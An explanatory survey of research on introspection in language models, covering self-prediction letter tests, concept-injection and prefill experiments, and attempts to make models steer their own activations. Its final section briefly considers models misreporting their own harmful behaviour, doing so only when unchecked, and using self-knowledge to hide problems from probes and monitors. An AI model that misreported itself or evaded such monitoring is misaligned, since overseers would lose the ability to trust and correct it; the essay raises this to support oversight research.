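When Binder and colleagues presented their results online, some readers doubted that the test involved introspection at all. Suppose we ask a model, "If you were asked for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, what would be the second letter of your answer?" The model could treat this as "What is the second letter of the next country in this list?" That is a two-step question about the world, like "Who was the mother of the 42nd US president?"

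On this view, the training taught models to ignore the words "if you were asked". A model would then predict itself well because it gives consistent answers to two versions of the same question. Another model would predict it less well because its answer would be based on a different country.

Binder and colleagues replied that the two questions differ because only the one about the mother has a factual answer, which any two capable models should give. In the country question, the right letter is "o" only because this particular model would say "Togo" after "Fiji", and outside models couldn't learn such choices well from examples. The researchers also pointed out that the trained models' predictions partly matched the odds of their answers and changed when the models' behaviour changed.

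They accept that a model may simply work out its answer and read a letter off it, but argue that people learn about themselves in a similar way. Someone who imagines standing at the lever in a trolley problem and realises they would pull it has learned something about their values.

The results on odds and on changed behaviour don't refute the objection, though, because we would expect both even if the model ignored the hypothetical. If a model treats the question as one about the list, it will still arrive at "Togo" about as often as it would normally output it, so its letters will roughly match its odds. If further training makes "China" more likely than "Togo", the letter will usually change to "h".

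The disagreement is therefore partly about what "access to itself" means. The letter depends on the model, so a correct answer conveys a fact about the model. But the model can answer correctly without treating that fact as being about itself.

Some prompts could show whether models ignore the hypothetical. A chat model asked for the capital of Australia might write "The capital of Australia is Canberra." If the prompt instead asks for the second letter of what the model would write, a model that predicts its output should answer "h", from "The", while one that only answers the question about Australia should answer "a", from "Canberra".

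### Would a similar model do just as well?

Another reader made a comparison with statistics. Suppose we split a dataset in half and fit a linear regression and a logistic regression to each half. The two linear models may agree with each other more than with the logistic ones because similar models make similar predictions, but nobody would say that linear regression can introspect. A language model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so it may predict itself best for the same reason.

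Song, Hu and Mahowald designed an experiment to control for this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They tested 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some of the OLMo models were almost identical because they had been trained on the same data in a different order.

Each test item has the start of a sentence and two possible next words. One item begins "Van Gogh surprised everyone by declaring his love to her and proposing", and the words are "marriage" and "fielder". The researchers first measured which word a model prefers, using its probabilities for the two words, $w_1$ and $w_2$, after the text $C$:

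$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(w_1 \mid C) - \log P(w_2 \mid C).$$

They then asked the model which word is the better continuation, 1 or 2, and calculated the same difference for the answers "1" and "2". They averaged this over both orders of the options to get $\Delta$Meta, which measures the preference a model reports when asked, rather than the preference it has when it writes ($\Delta$Direct).

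For every pair of models A and B, one study calculated how well A's reported preferences correlate with B's actual ones. It also measured how similar the two models are by correlating their actual preferences, which gives 1 when A and B are the same model. A regression then shows whether models predict themselves better than we would expect from similarity alone.

They used four datasets of 1,000 items each: sentences from Wikipedia, recent news, nonsense sentences with roughly normal grammar, and random strings of words. The first column of numbers in this table follows from their regression results:

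| Dataset | Correlation between a model's reported and actual preferences | Effect of similarity | Difference for unrelated models, after controlling for similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.35 | 0.40 | +0.05 |
| News | 0.39 | 0.83 | +0.07 |
| Nonsense | 0.16 | 0.49 | +0.08 |
| Random words | 0.18 | 0.56 | +0.09 |

If models had special access to their own preferences, the last column should be negative, because A's reports would fit other models less well than similarity predicts. It is positive on all four datasets. On Wikipedia, for example, if an unrelated model's preferences correlate with A's at 0.9, the regression predicts that A's reports will correlate with that model's preferences at 0.36, while A's reports correlate with A's own preferences at 0.35.

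The nearly identical OLMo models showed no sign of special access either. Each model's reports matched its own preferences better than the other OLMo models' preferences by only 0.003 to 0.008, and none of these differences was statistically significant. A similar experiment, in which models chose the more grammatical of two sentences, also found no advantage.

The OLMo comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model's reports about its own preferences would fit a nearly identical model almost as well. Suppose model A reads its own preferences, but with random errors, so that its reports correlate with them at 0.35. If model B's preferences correlate with A's at 0.97, A's reports will correlate with B's preferences at about 0.35 × 0.97, or 0.34. An advantage of only 0.01 would be easy to miss.

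The results for unrelated models are more convincing. By the same calculation, A's reports should correlate with the preferences of an unrelated model with a similarity of 0.9 at about 0.32, but the regression gives 0.36. Models therefore seem to answer from a general sense of which word fits, which they have in common, and not from their own particular preferences. (Capable models may raise the 0.36 somewhat, since they are probably more alike and their answers also track preferences better.)

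This experiment differs from the one by Binder and colleagues in several ways. The models had no training for the task, and they chose between two words given in the question, so they didn't need to come up with a word or spell it. Only two of the six versions of the question asked which word "you" are more likely to produce. The others asked which word or sentence is better, or which word is likely to come next, and a model can answer those correctly without reporting its own preferences. On Wikipedia and news text, nearly every model preferred the original word, which makes it hard to tell the models apart.

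*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts the two experiments and calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. But the experiments don't contradict each other, because Binder and colleagues also found that models did poorly without training. Song, Hu and Mahowald suggest training may explain the difference. They also object that Binder and colleagues didn't control for similarity, beyond training both models on the same examples. To find out how much similarity matters in that experiment, researchers would have to include a near-copy among the outside models, such as a version of Llama 70B with a different random seed.

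### Lindsey's interpretation

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, proposes an interpretation that fits both sets of results. Lindsey accepts that a model is better at modelling itself than other models are at modelling it, and attributes this to the model's privileged access to its "own set of learned abstractions", meaning the concepts it formed during training. But Lindsey doesn't think these results show that a model is explicitly aware of its own processing.

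Laos, Peru and Fiji, the countries in the list, all have four letters, and so does Togo. A model that detects this pattern will use it both to continue the list and to predict its own continuation. A model that sorts countries by continent would have to learn the pattern from examples. The first model has an advantage, but it doesn't need any information about how it chooses countries.

If Lindsey is right, a model with almost the same concepts should do almost as well. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found this in its main experiment. The researchers took activations from Llama 3.1 8B, fed them into several models, and trained those models to describe the kind of text that produces them. The score measures how well the descriptions predict when Llama's activations are strong, with 100 as a perfect correlation:

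| Model giving the description | Single features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (itself) | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a pretrained translation step | 45.2 | 33.8 |

Llama 3 8B, the previous version of the model, did as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B did badly on full activations, but improved a lot when the researchers first trained a step that translates the smaller model's activations into its own format. Much of the advantage in this task therefore comes from having a compatible format, which another model can partly acquire. (An outside model that predicts letters has a harder job, because it sees only text and never the other model's activations.)

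A model can also learn to report behaviour that its training examples didn't describe. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to say whether and how its answer to a question would change without a hint. All the examples described the model as it was before this training, but its behaviour shifted somewhat during training. On new questions where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanations fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgments of people in Reddit stories and 63% for refusals.

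This happened only when the researchers also trained the model to stay close to its original behaviour. Without that constraint, its explanations fitted the old behaviour better. Guo and colleagues then changed the model's activations at many points and measured the effect on both its answers and its explanations. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the constraint. Some correlation is unavoidable because the model reads the same question in both cases, but the higher figure suggests that the model reused the computation behind its answer to explain it.

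Even so, examples from a different model with similar behaviour often worked too, which again fits the idea that success depends on how much the two models have in common. Guo and colleagues don't claim that their model is aware of its own thinking.

### How strict should the definition be?

The argument for privileged access depends on the claim that the other model lacked some information. But an observer with a copy of the model and enough computing power lacks no information, since they can run it. Definitions of privileged access therefore have to limit what the observer may do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) limits the observer to studying behaviour, and asks whether a model can access internal information that such study can't reliably recover.

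In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) instead define introspection as a process that gives information about an AI's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They were responding to Comşa and Shanahan, who proposed that a report is introspective if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause it.

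Song and colleagues object that this is too easy to satisfy. Suppose a researcher takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. If the person then correctly says they have a fever, the fever caused the report, but anyone else could have made the same report by reading the thermometer.

Comşa and Shanahan's example was a model that judges its own sampling temperature from a sentence it has just written. Song and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models, at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models wrote a factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft), then said whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always said "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. In a second experiment, models judged the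 temperature used to generate their own sentences and other models' sentences. They were no more accurate on their own sentences than on other models', and no better than chance on either.

Temperature is an especially hard test because the software applies it after the last layer and the network never receives the setting. A model could still infer a high temperature if the text contained many words to which it had given a low probability, but these models apparently didn't. The experiment also concerns text that already exists, so it provides little evidence about whether models can predict what they will write.

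Under the stricter definition, even perfect spelling of the next word might not count as introspection. A third party with access to the model can run it on "Near the summits of Mount", see "Fuji" and read off the "u". That costs about as much as asking the model for the letter, and at temperature zero it should always give the right answer. (Song and colleagues still cite Binder and colleagues' results as evidence of privileged access, presumably because the outside observer in those experiments was a different model.)

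Longer outputs could meet the definition more easily, because they take a lot of computation to produce. In the test by Naphade and colleagues, for example, GPT 5.2 forecast its verdicts on ethical dilemmas with far less computation than the long reasoning behind those verdicts required. The forecasts matched the verdicts better than its immediate opinions did, but to count as introspection they would have to beat every other method that a third party could use with as little computation.

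## Would success show that the model monitors itself?

A model could name the second letter of its next word every time and still be unable to stop itself from writing something harmful. To monitor itself, it would have to take three steps:

1. forecast a property of the text it is about to write,
2. represent that property as a fact about its own coming output,
3. use that fact to report a problem or change course.

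Letter and word tests measure only the forecast, and their design keeps the model from acting on it.

A model could predict its own words perfectly without those predictions changing what it writes. Suppose a model would answer a rude customer with "Idiot". Asked in a separate conversation for the second letter of that reply, it correctly answers "d". But when the customer's message arrives, nobody asks for a prediction, and the model writes "Idiot".

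Another model might never write "Idiot" because its developers trained it until the word became extremely unlikely. That training would improve the model's output without giving it any information about that output. The model couldn't accurately answer whether it had come close to insulting the customer, because it never forecast an insult.

The philosophers Kammerer and Frankish count neither model as introspective. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* quotes their definition, under which a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour.

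### Using a word and representing it as one's own

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense, privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access means that a report depends on more than can be learned from the input. Second-order computation means that the report comes from a representation of another representation.

They explain the difference with an analogy from programming. An ordinary program that stores the number 7 can add to it or print it. Some programs can also look up a description of what they have stored, for example that it is a whole number, and act on that. Every layer of a transformer uses the activations below it, much as an ordinary program uses its numbers. For second-order computation, the model would also need something like those descriptions. In the "Fuji" example, both "Fuji" and something that stands for "this is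 the word I am about to write" would have to be active in the network.

According to Singh and colleagues, self-simulation, in which the model works out "Fuji" internally and then spells it, meets only the first condition. It involves privileged access because the word isn't in the prompt, where an observer could read it. The similarity objection still applies, since a nearly identical model might arrive at the same word. But once the model has worked out "Fuji", it only has to spell it like any other word, and doesn't need the information that the word is its own. Singh and colleagues compare this to judging the sentiment of a review, which also depends on internal activations but which nobody calls introspection.

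A higher score on the letter test wouldn't show whether the model monitors itself, because both accounts predict correct letters. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule might be right every time without monitoring anything.

An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) shows how hard it is to rule out simpler explanations. They trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as which flat to buy, using random weights for the features of each option. The training examples never stated the weights. When asked how much each feature mattered, the model gave answers that correlated with the weights behind its choices (a correlation of 0.54). Models without the training couldn't guess the weights, so the answers weren't common sense. But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge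 that the training may have given the model a stored fact about its preferences, which it could recall without monitoring how it makes a choice.

Singh and colleagues suggest that the evidence would be stronger if a representation of the model's own processing worked across the range of cases it is supposed to cover, and if the model used it, for example to hedge or correct itself. Researchers should also be able to separate the representation from the cue that triggers it.

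Letter forecasts do badly on the first of these points. If training taught a model to represent its coming answer as its own, we might expect it to get better at other questions about that answer. But models trained to forecast letters and words could still barely predict whether they would abandon an answer when challenged. This is only weak evidence that they lack such a representation, because some of those questions may require more computation than a single pass allows.

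### Can the model get the answer from the prompt?

Some experiments that seem to show self-monitoring don't even establish privileged access. Singh and colleagues found that a classifier given only the input could predict some labels derived from a model's activations as accurately as the model could.

They found the same for an experiment on conflicting beliefs. For example, a model has learned that the capital of France is Paris, but the prompt claims that it is Rome. Researchers measured how strongly the activations favoured each answer, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were right 42% to 54% of the time, while a classifier that saw only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% to 57%.

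The classifier had more examples to learn from (up to 450, compared with 30 for the models), so the comparison wasn't fair. But the result shows that much of the answer can be predicted without the model's activations during the task. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier uses simple properties such as how common a name is.

### Noticing a change, or just something odd

Another kind of experiment does ensure privileged access, because the text contains no clue to the answer. Researchers add the activation pattern for a concept, such as "bread", while the model processes an unrelated prompt, and ask whether it detects an injected thought. In Lindsey's experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the change and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without a change.

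Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone and put the concept in the prompt, with lines such as "You are obsessed with" followed by the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had detected some of the real changes to their activations, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. The researchers then gave the models the option of answering that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama did about as well as chance, Qwen usually answered that nothing had happened, and Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish changes to the prompt from changes to its activations.

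An unusual prompt changes a model's activations, as any prompt does, so a model could be right that its state is unusual and wrong only about the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a model that really monitors itself might make this mistake. They conclude only that the original experiment can't show that models detect changes to their activations specifically, because a general sensitivity to odd situations would produce the same answers.

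Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models can notice a change in their activations without knowing what it is. They tested two much larger open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. When Qwen noticed a change but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Changing the activations also made Qwen more willing to agree with false claims. At one setting, it said 29% of the time that it could feel itself having hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that at the same setting, so Lederman and Mahowald think some of the detection is real.

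Qwen may detect that something about its own state is unusual, but it often can't identify what. This is almost the reverse of a letter forecast, where a model that answers "u" has the content right but may not represent the word as its own.

### Does the inner mechanism matter?

On a functional view, what matters is whether a model's reports about itself are reliable and caused by the state they describe. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) take this view in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, replying to Singh and colleagues. They count detecting an internal anomaly as introspection if the anomaly causes the report, the model doesn't infer the anomaly from text it has already written, and the report is more than a direct translation of the anomaly into words.

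The researchers changed the activations at one of ten positions in a fixed text and asked three small models which position it was. The models were right 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. However, the researchers had selected concepts that worked well, and Llama 3.1 8B also reported a change in over a third of the trials without one. Random changes of the same size didn't produce correct answers, so the models weren't simply reacting to large activations, unlike the rule Singh and colleagues imagined.

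Zou and colleagues also found two small groups of attention heads, one that affects whether a model reports a change and another that affects which position it names. When they reset the first group to its normal state, the models reported fewer changes, even if the second group still carried information about the position. A network can therefore contain information about its own state that never reaches its answer. Something similar might explain why probes can extract more information about a coming response than the model can report, though nobody has tested this.

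The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Lindsey also defines introspective awareness functionally, but requires the model to represent its state internally as well as report it accurately. The report must causally depend on that state and must not rely on reading past outputs. Lindsey's experiments offer only indirect evidence for such a representation. Singh and colleagues accept that theirs isn't the only way to define introspection.

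For practical purposes, accurate forecasts may be enough, however the model produces them. People are right to rely on smoke alarms, which have no concept of fire. But the mechanism matters when conditions change, since steam from a shower can also set off the alarm. Similarly, a model might forecast its insults well by reacting to hostile prompts, then miss an insult that follows a friendly prompt.

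### Words put in a model's mouth

An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* comes closer to monitoring. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence about, for example, an old clock, and asked which word came to mind. Lindsey then began the model's reply for it with a random word, such as "bread" (a technique called prefilling), and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually said it was an accident.

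Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it read the sentence. Opus 4.1 now disowned the word less often, and in some cases made up a reason why bread had come to mind. The experiment covered 50 pairs of sentences and words and included several controls:

- Lindsey added the pattern for an unrelated word, to check that the effect didn't come from just any change.
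- Lindsey added "bread" after the prefilled answer instead of before it, which didn't have a similar effect.
- The model also had to copy out the sentence, to check that the pattern hadn't simply overwritten it.

The timing is the most informative part. If a model decided whether it meant to say "bread" by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said, the changed activations should matter only if they affected that new calculation. Lindsey concludes that the model instead refers back to what it had computed before the answer, which acts as a record of its intention.

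A model can predict a letter of its next word from the word and its spelling alone. But to disown a word in the text, such as by calling "bread" an accident, it has to compare that word with the one it was going to say. Pickering and Garrod describe the same kind of check in speech, and a letter test can't include it.

The comparison still doesn't prove that the model represents the intention as its own. Models learn from text in which people correct typing errors and apologise for slips, so they need to detect when a word doesn't fit. Adding "bread" to the earlier activations might simply make the word seem to fit. Lindsey mentions that tracking how likely each word was helps with predicting text in general. The check also happens after the word has appeared, so it can't prevent a mistake by itself.

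A follow-up study used the intentions that a model forms without any added concept. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave Llama 3.1 70B an open request, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. The model answered and then judged whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. Before that judgment, the researchers replaced the stored activations for the user's request with those for a specific one, such as to describe haggis:

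| How the answer began | Verdict without the swap | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose its own topic | Not prefilled | The model wrongly reported a prefill, on all eight topics for at least one timing of the swap |
| The researchers prefilled the topic, such as "Haggis is" | Prefilled, with a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 | The probability fell below 0.01 on four of the five topics tested, and to 0.16 on the fifth |

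Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares its answer with a stored intention. But the activations they swapped also contain the request itself. After the swap, the model may have detected a mismatch between an answer about some other food and a request to describe haggis, which it could do without a stored intention.

The study also found that models react differently to their own text than to other models' text, but don't base these reports on that reaction. Each of five chat models was more certain about the next token when reading its own answers than when reading other models' answers to the same questions. This reaction depends partly on how surprising each token is to the model. The swap, however, changed the verdict through a different part of the activations.

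Models are far from reliable at disowning words they did not choose. In Lindsey's experiment, the effect appeared only in a limited range of layers and was stronger in Opus 4 and 4.1 than in the other Claude models. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, found that ten open models reported intending an average of 25.3% of the responses that had a forced beginning.

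### Can models control their activations on request?

To change course, a model has to influence its own processing as well as detect it. Lindsey told Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The activation pattern for "aquariums" was stronger than when the models were told not to think about it, although it was usually above its normal level in both cases. But the prompt named the word, and reading a word tends to leave some trace of it in a model's later activations.

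An earlier study by Ji-An and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem. The model saw sentences with labels based on its activations, then had to produce activations that matched one of the labels. If the label went with kind sentences, the model could succeed by writing a kind sentence. In some trials the researchers replaced the model's sentence with a fixed one, but the activations might still have reflected the sentence the model was about to write.

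*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) removed these clues. The researchers told four open models to repeat one fixed sentence over 50 turns and maximise a score, without explaining what it measured. After each turn, a probe converted the model's activations into a score from 0 to 100 for a property such as how positive the sentence seemed. For comparison, the researchers reversed the score in some sessions and made it random in others. A model that controls its activations should move them in opposite directions for the normal and reversed scores.

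The results were weak. In the sentiment test on the middle layer, the activations became more positive in all three conditions, even when the score was random. Across all tests, the difference between the normal and reversed scores was significant and in the expected direction in 45 of 120 cases:

| What the score measured | Significant results |
|---|---|
| Sentiment | 24 of 40 |
| Moral acceptability | 13 of 40 |
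| Truth | 8 of 40 |

All the effects were small, less than half a standard deviation. Some of the sentiment results may not show control, because a high score is itself good news. If a sentence initially seems slightly positive, the normal score will be high and the reversed score low. Repeatedly seeing high scores might make the model's activations more positive, and low scores more negative, even if the model isn't trying to control them. The random scores don't rule this out, since they are neither high nor low on average.

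The researchers stress that failing this test doesn't prove a model lacks control. The four models also date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### What self-monitoring would mean for safety

A model that could monitor itself might warn people that it was about to give dangerous advice, or stop before giving it. It could also flag gaps in its reasoning or explain its actions, which Lindsey sees as a possible route to more transparent AI. The same ability could make a model harder to oversee if it used information about itself to hide problems.

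Warnings don't require second-order computation, but they do have to be accurate, especially when harm is rare. Suppose 10 of a model's 10,000 answers are harmful. If the model predicts 9 of them but also flags 5% of its harmless answers, it will raise about 500 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of its warnings will be correct. Those warnings could still be useful if each one only triggered a second check by another system, but they would be far less useful if each one blocked the answer.

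The warning also has to identify the problem. If a model outputs "apple" whenever it detects something unusual, whatever the cause, the people overseeing it have little to act on.

A model could foresee its output perfectly and still misreport it. If it predicts that its next answer will be harmless and the answer is harmful, it may have failed to foresee the harm, or it may have misreported what it foresaw. Letter tests can't show which to expect, because a model has no obvious reason to misstate a letter. It might have a reason to misreport harmful behaviour, since developers train models to avoid harm and may penalise them for admitting to it. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predict less harmful behaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general, though this could be an honest mistake.

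Researchers can compare a model's forecasts with its outputs, as they do in letter tests. This comparison would expose a model that often misreports itself, but not one that misreports itself only when nobody can check. Lindsey therefore suggests that if models become good at introspection, interpretability research may be most important for building "lie detectors" for what they say about themselves. Such tools would have to read the activations directly. The small effects in the neurofeedback experiment are encouraging because they suggest that the models tested couldn't easily change what a probe finds.
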